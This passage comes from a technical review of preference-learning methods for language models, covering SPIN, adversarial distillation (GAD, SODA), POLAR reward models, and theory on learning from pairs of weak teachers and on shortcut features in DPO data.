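The first logarithm measures how much the strong model's probability for a response *y* of length |*y*| has changed from its starting value, and the second measures how much the weak model's probability changed during its own training. The constant γ sets the size of the strong model's target change, which equals the weak model's change at γ = 1 and is twice as large at γ = 0.5. The response can be good or bad, because the strong model learns from how the weak model's probability for it changed. Responses marked as rejected in the original dataset also worked.

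Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2 1.5B with DPO on UltraFeedback, which raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 2.4% to 4.0%. Transferring that change to Qwen2 7B raised the larger model's win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, while training the 7B model directly with DPO on UltraFeedback left it at 39.3%. Zhu and colleagues don't know why a small gain in the 1.5B model produced a large one in the 7B model. Transferring the change from a 0.5B model whose alignment DPO had not improved still raised the 7B model to 45.0%, so the weak model's score is a poor predictor of how useful its change will be.

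This method ranks sources in a sense, since it treats the trained version of the weak model as better than the untrained one. It still depends on judgments, because GPT-4 scored the UltraFeedback responses used to train the weak model. The tests used models from only one family, and Zhu and colleagues did not design the loss with safety or honesty in mind.

Delta learning and WSPO both require knowing which model is better, but often each is better at different problems. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid ranking whole models in *Learning from One Another*, a paper at an ICML workshop on AI for mathematics. One generator writes both the chosen response and a version with a deliberate fault, which becomes the rejected response. The fault can be a step that contradicts earlier reasoning, a premature conclusion, or an invented outside justification for otherwise correct mathematics.

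The label then depends on the planted fault, much as an RLCD label depends on the prompt, and both responses come from the same generator and share most of its tendencies. Su and colleagues used a reward score to compare responses from the student, Qwen3-4B, with those from Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. After training, the student moved towards Nemotron's responses where those had scored higher, and stayed close to its own where they had scored higher. This suggests that a model can pass on a particular strength without being better overall. Planting faults still relies on the faults resembling the student's real mistakes, and the damaged translations had the same weakness.

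## Rewarding a model for matching a preferred source

A developer can take every chosen response from a trusted source and the rejected responses from the student, replacing the rejected ones as the student improves. This way, the developer doesn't have to guess which faults to plant. The student learns from any differences between its responses and the trusted source's, and it succeeds by becoming harder to tell apart from that source.

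### Self-play against a fixed dataset

SPIN applied this idea to language models in early 2024. It starts with a student trained by SFT and reuses the SFT dataset. In each round, the student answers the dataset's prompts, and the developer trains a new version to prefer the dataset's response to the student's. The new version then writes the rejected responses for the next round.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* presents this as a game. One player tries to tell the two sources apart, and the other tries to write responses that the first can't tell from the dataset's. The game doesn't need a second network, because the algebra behind DPO lets the new student play both parts. Let *p_t* be the last round's student, *p_θ* the new one, *y* the dataset's response and *y′* the old student's response. The loss is

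$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The experiments use ℓ(*z*) = −log σ(*z*), which makes this the DPO loss with λ in place of β and the previous round's student as the reference model.

Training stops when the student writes every possible response with the same probability as the dataset's source. The pair (*y*, *y′*) is then exactly as likely as (*y′*, *y*), so any preference the student could learn would be wrong as often as it was right. Since ℓ is convex, the wrong cases would raise the loss at least as much as the right ones would lower it, so no change to the student can reduce the loss. While the two sources still differ, a further change lowers the loss for some value of λ.

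A second theorem gives the size of each step. If training finds the exact minimum of the loss, then

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, and the dataset's source gives the first one 60% of the time while the student gives it 50% of the time. With λ = 1, the next student gives it 60% of the time. With λ = 5, the rate rises only to 52%. With λ = 0.1, the value in SPIN's first three rounds, it jumps to 98%, and the following round would overshoot in the other direction. Real training stops long before the exact minimum, so the student changes much less. Under the formula, though, a round can overshoot the source, even though the student stops changing only when it matches the source.

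SPIN's developers tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mistral, using 50,000 prompts from the model's own SFT data.

| Training | Average of six benchmarks | School mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 |
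| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 |
| SPIN, round 4, then the same DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 |

Training the model further to imitate the dataset made it slightly worse, while training it on comparisons between the dataset's responses and its own improved it by 5 points. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, also rose from 5.94 to 6.78 after three rounds.

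The gains shrank each round. The developers cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one, and both changes would shrink the gains even if the model could still improve. The model did still have room to improve, since training on judged pairs afterwards added another 0.89 points. The developers, however, took the shrinking gains as a sign that it was reaching its limit.

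The chosen responses come from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues that its creators generated with OpenAI's models. The paper describes these responses as human, but the student was learning to match a stronger chatbot.

One of the paper's sample prompts is a question about how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with growth nearby. The dataset's response says that it has no access to the latest figures and suggests official sources. The starting model's response cites "given material" that doesn't exist and says that Horsham is growing significantly faster. After three rounds, the student's response opens with the disclaimer it picked up from the dataset, that it lacks recent data, but it still gives a forecast of 2.3% a year and attributes it to a 2019 PwC report.

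Later papers changed SPIN's loss because training can become unstable near its target. When the student writes the same text as the dataset, the two terms in the loss cancel, and the loss no longer depends on the student. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) attributes the instability to this cancellation. *SPACE* (2025) scores the dataset's responses and the student's separately, and proves that training can then reach the target and stay there.

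### A separate model that tells teacher from student

A developer who wants a small model to learn from a proprietary one usually sees only the teacher's text, not its probabilities. The standard approach is SFT on that text. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, propose generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which adds a second network called a discriminator. It starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer that gives each response a single score. The student *G* and the discriminator *D* then pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

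$$\max_G \min_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(G(x))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator is trained like an ordinary reward model, with the teacher's response always the chosen one. The student writes eight responses to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The discriminator then trains on the new responses, and the cycle repeats.

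Both networks need a warm-up, in which the student imitates the teacher for one pass through the data while the discriminator learns to tell their responses apart. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7B student did no better than with SFT alone. A larger discriminator didn't help, perhaps because it distinguishes the two too easily.

Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each test prompt, GPT-4o wrote an answer and rated both that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's percentage of the combined ratings, so 50 means GPT-4o rated the student's answers and its own equally.

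| Student | Before training | SFT on the teacher's responses | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The teacher scored 51.7. GAD also beat SFT in all 15 comparisons on three other sets of prompts. When people compared the outputs of three of the students, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in almost every comparison. The SFT student shared more short runs of words with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet scored lower, so copying the teacher's phrasing doesn't explain GAD's advantage.

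The most informative test froze the discriminator after training it. Within about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. A frozen discriminator keeps rewarding a shortcut feature, such as length, however much the student overuses it. With regular updates to the discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. An updated discriminator can learn that very long responses now come from the student and stop rewarding them.

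GAD training increased the 14B student's average response length from 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher averaged 329. Length may therefore have raised the student's score, since GPT-4o rated the answers partly on their level of detail.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, repeated the comparison for two students with three other judges. GAD again beat SFT, by an average of 0.1 to 2.4 points depending on the student and judge, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. They then filled half of each discriminator batch with responses from earlier versions of the student, so that the discriminator would still detect old mistakes. This added another 1.0 to 2.0 points.

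*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies a more basic weakness, which is that a discriminator can separate teacher from student perfectly but be useless for ranking the student's own responses. Suppose it scores the teacher's response 3 and all eight of the student's about −3. The student learns only from the differences among its eight scores, which here are mostly noise. The usual algorithm also divides those differences by their spread, which turns tiny random differences into full-sized rewards.

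#### Whether the rejected responses need to keep changing

In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a much simpler method on GAD's data. They collected one response per prompt from the untrained student and labelled GPT-5-Chat's response as better. After a short SFT warm-up, they trained the student with DPO on these fixed pairs. Across four students and four test sets, SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 cases, by 0.9 points on average. Training the 7B student took about 4 hours, compared with about 40 for GAD.

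Replacing the rejected responses partway through training made the results worse. Llama 3.2 3B scored 49.1 with the original responses, 48.1 when Chen and colleagues replaced them after 100 steps, and 47.4 when they did so after 200. They attribute this to the partly trained student's responses no longer being reliably worse than the teacher's. The result fits Ma and colleagues' finding that old responses are worth keeping. SPIN benefited from new responses, but it also kept those from the previous round and reset its reference model each time.

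The results still depended on which model wrote the rejected responses. Taking them from a student model from another family lowered scores by about a point, and using deliberately poor responses from GPT-4o-mini lowered them by 1.5 to 2.2 points. Chen and colleagues expect their method to work less well for students with around 72 billion parameters or more, because their first attempts may be as good as the teacher's.

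SODA's pairs closely resemble the stronger-over-own pairs in the CLAIR experiments, where training on those pairs made the student worse at difficult questions. The warm-up and the choice of tests may each explain some of the difference in results. Imitating a teacher's style probably raises GPT-4o's ratings of chatbot answers more than it raises scores on a benchmark of difficult questions.

### POLAR: recognising the same author

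GAD's discriminator learns to recognise one particular teacher. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, train a reward model called POLAR to compare authors in general. It reads a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response, and gives the candidate a score. In pre-training, one model writes two responses, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and a different model writes *b*. POLAR learns to score *a*₂ above *b* when *a*₁ is the reference:

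$$L_{\text{pre-train}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)\big]$$

The developer chooses two models at random and never has to decide which is better, so this source label contains no information about quality and can't be wrong about it. Such labels are also easy to produce in bulk. Dou and colleagues generated 3.6 trillion tokens with 184 models, 78 of which were versions of a single model saved at different points in its training.

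In the next stage, people rank three responses that one model wrote to the same prompt. The best becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst. Because all three responses come from the same model, recognising the source no longer helps, and POLAR has to learn which differences people care about.

Training a student with POLAR requires a good reference response for each prompt, written by a person or a strong model. The student's reward is higher when POLAR rates its response as closer to that reference.

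Dou and colleagues trained four models by reinforcement learning with POLAR and with five conventional reward models. The table gives average scores on 20 benchmarks. The best conventional reward model was WorldPM, which has 72 billion parameters, compared with POLAR's 7 billion.

| Model being trained | Before | WorldPM | POLAR | SFT on POLAR's references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 63.18 | 56.44 |
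| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 56.33 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.90 | 54.66 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 70.47 | 65.82 |

The last column shows that imitating the references helped only the largest model, so the references alone don't explain the gains. But the comparison between POLAR and the conventional reward models is uneven, because only POLAR had a reference for every prompt.

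An ablation on InternLM3 measured how much each component contributed. A conventional reward model trained on the same human rankings raised the average to 59.73. Adding references raised it to 60.76, and adding the pre-training raised it to 63.18. The pre-training, in which the model learns to recognise authors, therefore contributed 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained, and 3.2 of 6.1 with a 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR. Every version used the human rankings, so the ablation doesn't show how well recognising authorship would work by itself.

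POLAR did even better at predicting people's choices. On science and technical questions, it picked the response people preferred 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best conventional model. POLAR was given the top-ranked response as a reference and had to choose between the second and third. Dou and colleagues tested the other models with and without the reference and kept the better result, but those models had never been trained with references.

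High accuracy at predicting people's choices was a poor guide to how well a model worked as a training reward. The version without pre-training was competitive on accuracy but clearly worse as a reward.

### What matching can reach

Ma and colleagues prove what the ideal discriminator's score would be. If τ is the teacher's probability of writing a response and *q* is the student's, then

$$r^*(x,y) = \log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

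where *c*(*x*) is the same for every response to the prompt. The score implied by SPIN's loss has the same form, with the dataset's source as the teacher.

This formula doesn't include quality. Suppose the teacher gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, while the student is wrong only 10% of the time. Without the constant, the wrong answer scores log(0.7/0.1), or about 1.9, and the right answer scores log(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1. Training would push the student towards the teacher's mistake until the student made it as often as the teacher. The same training helps where the student is worse than the teacher. The human translations that scored below a machine's would be equally poor targets.

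SPIN's developers accept this point, writing that a fixed target "imposes a ceiling" on the student, and suggest looking for targets that change during training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes SPIN as recovering a "demonstration-level policy", meaning a student about as good as its examples. GAD's discriminator keeps the reward informative by continually adapting to the student's current habits, but its target is always the same teacher.

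Some scores seem to exceed the ceiling set by the teacher. GAD's 14B student scored 52.1 and its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7, while SODA's version of Llama 3.1 8B scored above the teacher on all four test sets. These are weak counterexamples. The 14B student scored 50.0 before any training, only 1.7 points below its teacher, so the test has little room to separate strong models. In one of Ma and colleagues' GAD runs, the discriminator still picked out the teacher's response about 89% of the time on average, so that student was far from matching its teacher, whatever its score, and hadn't reached the point where improvement should stop in theory.

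A student can also outperform its teacher by matching it imperfectly. If a teacher gets a question right 60% of the time and scatters its errors over many wrong answers, a student that always gives the teacher's most common answer will always be right. Ye and colleagues found a similar tendency in a toy experiment, where the GAD student concentrated on a few of the teacher's common outputs while the SFT student spread its outputs across all of them. Favoring common outputs removes the teacher's occasional errors, but it would make the teacher's usual mistakes even more frequent.

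*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tests the ceiling more directly, in a setting where the student has access to the teacher's probabilities. It multiplies the matching reward by a factor that works much like 1/λ in SPIN's update. A factor of 1 trains the student to match the teacher, and a smaller one produces a student somewhere between its starting point and the teacher. With a factor of 1.25, the student outperformed both standard matching and the teacher in mathematics and in programming. A factor of 1.5 could make training unstable and the results worse.

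Exact matching limits a student to its teacher's level, but the student can go further by continuing in the same direction. In the main single-teacher comparison, the teacher was the same 4-billion-parameter model as the student, but with additional reinforcement learning in one subject. The difference between them was therefore mostly a real improvement, and exaggerating it was fairly safe. Between two unrelated models, exaggerating the difference by the same factor would also exaggerate differences in style and recurring errors.

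Even ordinary matching can amplify a fault. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranked a student's responses by how strongly the teacher's probabilities favoured them. In one setting, the favoured responses were more often correct. In another, which used Qwen3-4B, they were less often correct, and the teacher gave high rewards to pathological responses that were rare at first. Training made these responses common, and the student collapsed. Excluding them from training let the student recover, and starting from a cleaner student avoided the collapse.

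If an answer can be checked, the developer doesn't have to rely on matching alone. For tasks with no automatic check, *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to tell an expert's answers from the student's. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) points out that such methods replace the check entirely with the critic, and instead combines human demonstrations with checkable rewards in training. A check can reward a correct answer that the expert would never have written, whereas a critic would tend to penalize it as the student's work.

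## What the mathematics shows about learning from sources

The two groups that disagree about ranking responses by model size have each supported their view with a proof. Geng and colleagues prove, for a much simpler kind of model, that a gap between two weak teachers is usually enough to improve a stronger student. Curci and colleagues prove that any consistent difference between the responses of two fixed generators helps predict the label, however many pairs the developer collects. Both results hold, but they rest on different assumptions about the teachers' mistakes.

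### Following the difference between two teachers

Geng and colleagues replace the language model with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. The inputs, written *x*, are lists of *d* numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each has a correct answer, yes or no. A model is a list of *d* weights, written θ. The model multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is positive. One set of weights, θ*, always gives the correct answer.

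A model's weights define an arrow in *d*-dimensional space, and only the arrow's direction affects the model's answers. The error rate is the angle between this arrow and θ*, divided by 180°, so a model at 90° is right half the time. The cosine of the angle, α, measures how good the model is, from 0 for guessing to 1 for answering perfectly.

The student θ₀ learns from two teachers, θ_c and the less accurate θ_r. Both teachers answer yes or no to each input *x*, and the source label always marks θ_c's answer as chosen, even when it is wrong. Training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. If θ_c answers yes and θ_r answers no, the update adds a small multiple of *x* to the student's weights, and in the opposite case it subtracts the same multiple. With yes written as 1 and no as 0, the update is proportional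 to (*y_c* − *y_r*)*x*, so it doesn't depend on the student's current weights.

The inputs to which a teacher answers yes lie, on average, in the direction of that teacher's arrow, because everything to the side cancels by symmetry. The average update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_c - y_r)\,x\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}\right)$$

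The student moves in a straight line, towards the stronger teacher's direction and away from the weaker one's. If *v* is the difference in the large brackets, its component along θ* is α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever θ_c is the better teacher, even if both teachers are poor and the student is already better than either.

The rest of *v* comes from the teachers' errors, and it does harm when it pushes the student further in a direction where it is already wrong. Geng and colleagues calculate how fast the student's cosine with θ* changes at the start of training. It rises exactly when

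$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v \rangle$$

Here α₀ is the student's cosine, and *e*₀ and *e_v* are the parts of the student's direction and of *v* that are perpendicular to θ*. The left side is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student improves because a nearly perfect student has little left to gain. The right side is the noise, which is large when the errors in the update line up with the student's own.

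This calculation uses the average update. The full proof accounts for the randomness of training on small batches and shows that the student still improves if the learning rate is low enough, the batches grow with *d*, and training stops at the right time.

### An 80% accurate student

In the example Geng and colleagues give, the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. Their angles from θ* are 36°, 54° and 72°, with cosines of about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The useful signal is

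$$(0.588 - 0.309)(1 - 0.809^2) \approx 0.279 \times 0.345 \approx 0.096$$

The noise depends on the direction of the teachers' errors. Geng and colleagues draw each teacher at random from all the directions that have the required accuracy. In many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the teachers' errors overlap little with the student's. By their formula, about 1,614 dimensions are needed for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help, and they state the result for more than 2,000.

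That figure is very conservative. With random teachers, the noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 0.59/√*d*, which is 0.013 at 2,000 dimensions. The signal is seven times this standard deviation, so almost every pair would help. Fewer than 100 dimensions would be enough for 90% of pairs to help.

The labels are often wrong. Two such teachers disagree on about 44% of inputs, and when they do, the stronger one is right only 61% of the time. The student still improves, because the wrong labels don't consistently push it in any direction that affects its performance.

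The student doesn't improve by much, though. If the errors are all perpendicular, its accuracy rises from 80% to a peak of about 80.2% along its straight path, then returns to 80% at roughly twice the distance to the peak. If training never stops, its accuracy falls towards 57%, below both teachers, because the difference *v* eventually outweighs what the student knew at the start. A student that starts at 60% can gain about 2 percentage points from the same teachers.

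The theorem therefore explains why training on two weak sources can help, but not why an 8-billion-parameter model gained about six points from it. Geng and colleagues say that tuning a language model is more complex. One difference is that their loss keeps making equally large updates after the student has learned to order a pair correctly, while DPO's updates get smaller. The drop to 57% may therefore not happen with DPO.

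### Why the random draw matters

The claim that most teacher pairs help applies to a hypothetical population of teachers whose errors are equally likely to point in any direction. A developer who picks two Qwen models isn't sampling from that population. The inequality applies to any pair, however it was chosen, but checking it requires knowing θ*.

To see what could go wrong, let ρ_c and ρ_r be the cosines between each teacher's error direction and the student's. For the 80% student, the inequality becomes

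$$0.81\,\rho_c - 0.95\,\rho_r < 0.20$$

If the weaker teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, training harms the student from the first step once ρ_c exceeds 0.25. But if both teachers share the student's errors equally, the left side is negative and the condition holds easily. The weaker teacher has more of the shared error, so moving away from it corrects the student. Shared errors are therefore harmful mainly when the stronger teacher resembles the student more than the weaker teacher does.

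That situation may be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size.

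More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In delta learning, the stronger teacher is usually closer to the student's level, so it may well share more of the student's mistakes than the weaker teacher does. But agreement on wrong answers isn't the same as ρ, so these figures can't show whether a real pair crosses the 0.25 threshold.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Even excellent forecasters would therefore have strongly correlated errors.

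Real pairs with a genuine gap sometimes fail. Geng and colleagues found that two of their Qwen pairs made the student worse, but they didn't test whether shared errors were the reason.

### When a habit predicts the label

Counting pairs shows where Curci and colleagues' formula for shortcut features comes from. Suppose 70% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones contain bullet points, and someone guesses the labels from the bullet points alone. If the two generators' outputs are independent, the pairs divide as follows.

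| Bullet points in | Share of pairs | Guesser is right |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response only | 56% | Always |
| Rejected response only | 6% | Never |
| Both responses | 14% | Half the time |
| Neither response | 24% | Half the time |

The guesser is right on 56% of pairs and on half of another 38%, for a total of 75%. This equals one half plus half the gap between the two rates, *p_c* and *p_r*.

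Curci and colleagues assume that the generators write independently, but their formula holds without that assumption. The accuracy differs from one half only because of the difference between the first two rows of the table, which always equals *p_c* − *p_r*. The formula therefore also covers pairs in which one response is a revision of the other. A light edit weakens the shortcut because it leaves the two rates closer together, not because the texts depend on each other.

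The calculation does not involve quality, so the guesser does equally well whether every label is right or a third of them are wrong. A second, unrelated habit with the same two rates would raise the guesser's accuracy from 75% to about 84%.

More pairs from the same two generators only make the shortcut easier to detect. The guesser's accuracy is typically within about 4 points of 75% with 100 pairs, and within about 0.4 points with 10,000.

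#### Opposite habits in different subjects

An overall figure can hide the problem completely. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics and half are about programming, and the stronger generator's tendencies differ between the two.

| Prompts | Bullet points in chosen responses | Bullet points in rejected responses | Guesser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Programming | 20% | 80% | 80% |
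| All prompts together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The student receives the prompt as input, so it can learn to favour bullet points in mathematics and avoid them in programming, even though a developer who compares only the totals will find no difference between chosen and rejected responses. Curci and colleagues expect many real shortcut features to depend on the subject in this way. One example is the markers that some models put around a final answer in mathematics.

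### From predicting the label to changing the student

A feature that predicts the label could still have no effect on the student. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* supplies the missing step. It proves that, if the two responses in each pair come independently from a chosen distribution π_w and a rejected distribution π_l, the student that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

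With a fixed pair of generators, π_w is the larger model and π_l is the smaller one. The student becomes more likely to write anything that the larger model is more likely to write than the smaller one. SPIN's update has the same form, but its rejected source gradually comes to match the chosen one, whereas the ratio between two fixed generators never changes.

Suppose β = 1 and the larger model answers a prompt correctly 60% of the time, the smaller model 40% and the student 80%. The ratio multiplies the student's odds of being right by (0.6/0.4) ÷ (0.4/0.6), or 2.25. Its odds rise from 4:1 to 9:1, so it is right 90% of the time. The student started better than both sources and still improved, as the delta learning hypothesis predicts.

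Now suppose that on the same prompt the larger model uses bullet points 70% of the time, the smaller one 20% and the student 40%, and that bullet points have nothing to do with correctness. Training multiplies the student's odds of using bullet points by (0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.2/0.8), or about 9.3, which raises its rate to 86%, well above the larger model's 70%. The same pairs that make the student more correct also exaggerate its use of bullet points, and they change its formatting more because the two generators differ more in formatting than in correctness.

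The formula also works in reverse. On a prompt where the smaller model is right more often, the student's odds of being right fall.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* takes its theorem to suggest that the chosen responses limit how good the student can become. That follows if the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, since the student then ends up matching π_w, but not when both sources are weaker than the student, as the example shows. In either case, the formula describes the exact minimum of the loss, which real training doesn't reach.

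Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, draw on their earlier work with a simplified model to describe two ways DPO can pick up a shortcut feature. In the simpler case, the feature is more common in chosen responses, as with the bullet points above. In the other, which they call leakage, the feature is correlated with something that does matter. If responses with better reasoning also tend to have headings, DPO attributes part of the preference to the headings. Both effects come from the distribution that supplies the pairs, so even unlimited data from that distribution would not remove them.

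The proposed remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in style and are equally likely to be marked as chosen. A tie pushes against a habit only if the student already has it. If *m* is the difference between the student's implicit rewards for the two responses, the push is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), which is zero when the student has no preference and levels off when its preference is strong. Developers can make ties from source-labelled data by restyling the chosen response, but they have to know which styles to vary and keep the content the same.

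### What a pool of generators changes

Curci and colleagues also prove that drawing responses from many generators can remove the shortcut. With a pool, the gap *p_c* − *p_r* varies from pair to pair, and the guesser's accuracy depends on its average:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lvert\, \text{average of } (p_c - p_r) \,\big\rvert$$

If a generator that uses many bullet points supplies the chosen response as often as the rejected one, the average is zero and the guesser does no better than chance. This requires that the rule for picking the chosen response depend only on qualities the developer wants, and that those qualities be unrelated to style across the pool.

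Suppose a perfect judge, blind to style, labels pairs from the two generators in the 70% and 20% example, and prefers the first generator's response 80% of the time. If each generator's use of bullet points is unrelated to the quality of its response, they then appear in 60% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones, and the guesser's accuracy falls from 75% to 65%. The shortcut is weaker because the second generator's response is now chosen in a fifth of the pairs, but a gap remains because the better generator also uses more bullet points. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that a larger pool won't remove this gap if stronger models generally share some habit.

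Real judges don't meet the first condition either, since length and formatting sway them. They can also favour a generator that makes the same mistakes they do. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' work and found that this overrated models less accurate than the marker, especially those from the same company. Wrong answers were marked correct when they matched the marker's own. Using a pool of generators can't correct this bias, because it comes from the judge.

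#### Pools without a judge

Curci and colleagues sorted nine generators into three tiers by benchmark score and drew equally from the three possible pairings of tiers. In each pair, the higher tier's response was the chosen one. About two thirds of the chosen responses therefore came from the top tier and about two thirds of the rejected ones from the bottom, while the middle tier supplied the rest of both. The middle tier's traits roughly cancel, leaving a gap of about two thirds of the difference between the top and bottom tiers. The proposition therefore gives no reason to expect such a dataset to be free of shortcuts, which fits the partial improvement they measured.

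The pair of models also has to vary within each subject. If one pair answers all the mathematics prompts and another answers all the programming prompts, the dataset has four generators, but each subject still has a fixed pair. The result covers only one feature at a time, so a student that can recognise a family of models from other features of the text could learn a separate shortcut for each family, even where the families' habits cancel overall.

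In the logistic regression model, pooling also reduces error. Averaging the updates from ten independent teacher pairs keeps the useful signal and cuts the squared size of the error to a tenth, so the 80% student could gain about 1.7 points instead of 0.2. Sun and colleagues did something similar with language models, training a separate set of weight changes on each model pair and then merging them. Merging three pairs for reasoning tasks beat the best single pair by 2.1 points on average, and merging four for search tasks beat it by 4.3. But training on all the pairs together did worse than the best single pair, so in practice the benefit depended on how the pairs were combined, although the simple model predicts it for any kind of averaging.

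### Accurate labels or closely matched pairs

Yang and colleagues' theory for RLCD instead addresses how far apart the two sources should be. It represents each response's harmlessness, or another desired trait, as a single number. It assumes that the values of responses to a given prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a judge perceives each value with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1.

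If both responses come from the same prompt, this judge labels 75% of pairs correctly. By the same geometry as for the classifiers above, the judge's perceived difference has a correlation of 1/√2 with the true difference, which corresponds to an angle of 45° and so an error rate of 45/180, or one quarter. On close pairs, where the true values differ by at most 0.2, the judge is right only 52.8% of the time.

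RLCD generates responses from two prompts and always labels the response to the positive prompt as preferred. If the average values of the responses to the two prompts differ by *m*, the label is right with probability Φ(*m*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Yang and colleagues simulated close pairs for *m* = 3. The other rows below follow from the same assumptions.

| Gap between prompts, *m* | Labels that are right | Share of pairs that are close | Right labels among close pairs |
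|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 11.2% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 8.8% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 4.2% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1.2% | 57.4% |

A wider gap *m* between the averages makes the labels more accurate even on close pairs, although the label contains no information about the particular responses. When two responses differ by *d*, the odds that the positive prompt produced the better one are *e* to the power *md*. As the averages move further apart, pairs come out in the wrong order less often, even by a small amount. In this model, source labels are more accurate than the judge on the closest pairs once *m* is above about 1.1.

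Moving the prompts further apart also makes close pairs rare, and those are the pairs that would teach a reward model to make fine distinctions. At *m* = 3, only about one pair in 80 is close. A developer who widens the gap further gets almost perfect labels on comparisons that are too easy to teach much. Yang and colleagues recommend a gap wide enough for the labels to be reliable but not so wide that every pair is obvious. They also expect larger models to vary less, so the same two prompts would be further apart relative to that variation. They suggest milder wording in the prompts for larger models, though they hadn't tried it.

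RLCD's actual labels were far from the *m* = 3 case. Yang and colleagues checked them with a reward model trained on human preferences, and agreement ranged from 54% (harmlessness, pairs from the 7B model) to 74% (helpfulness, pairs from the 30B model). If that reward model is accurate, the corresponding gaps are only about 0.1 to 0.9. For these prompts, a stronger contrast might have been worth losing some close pairs.

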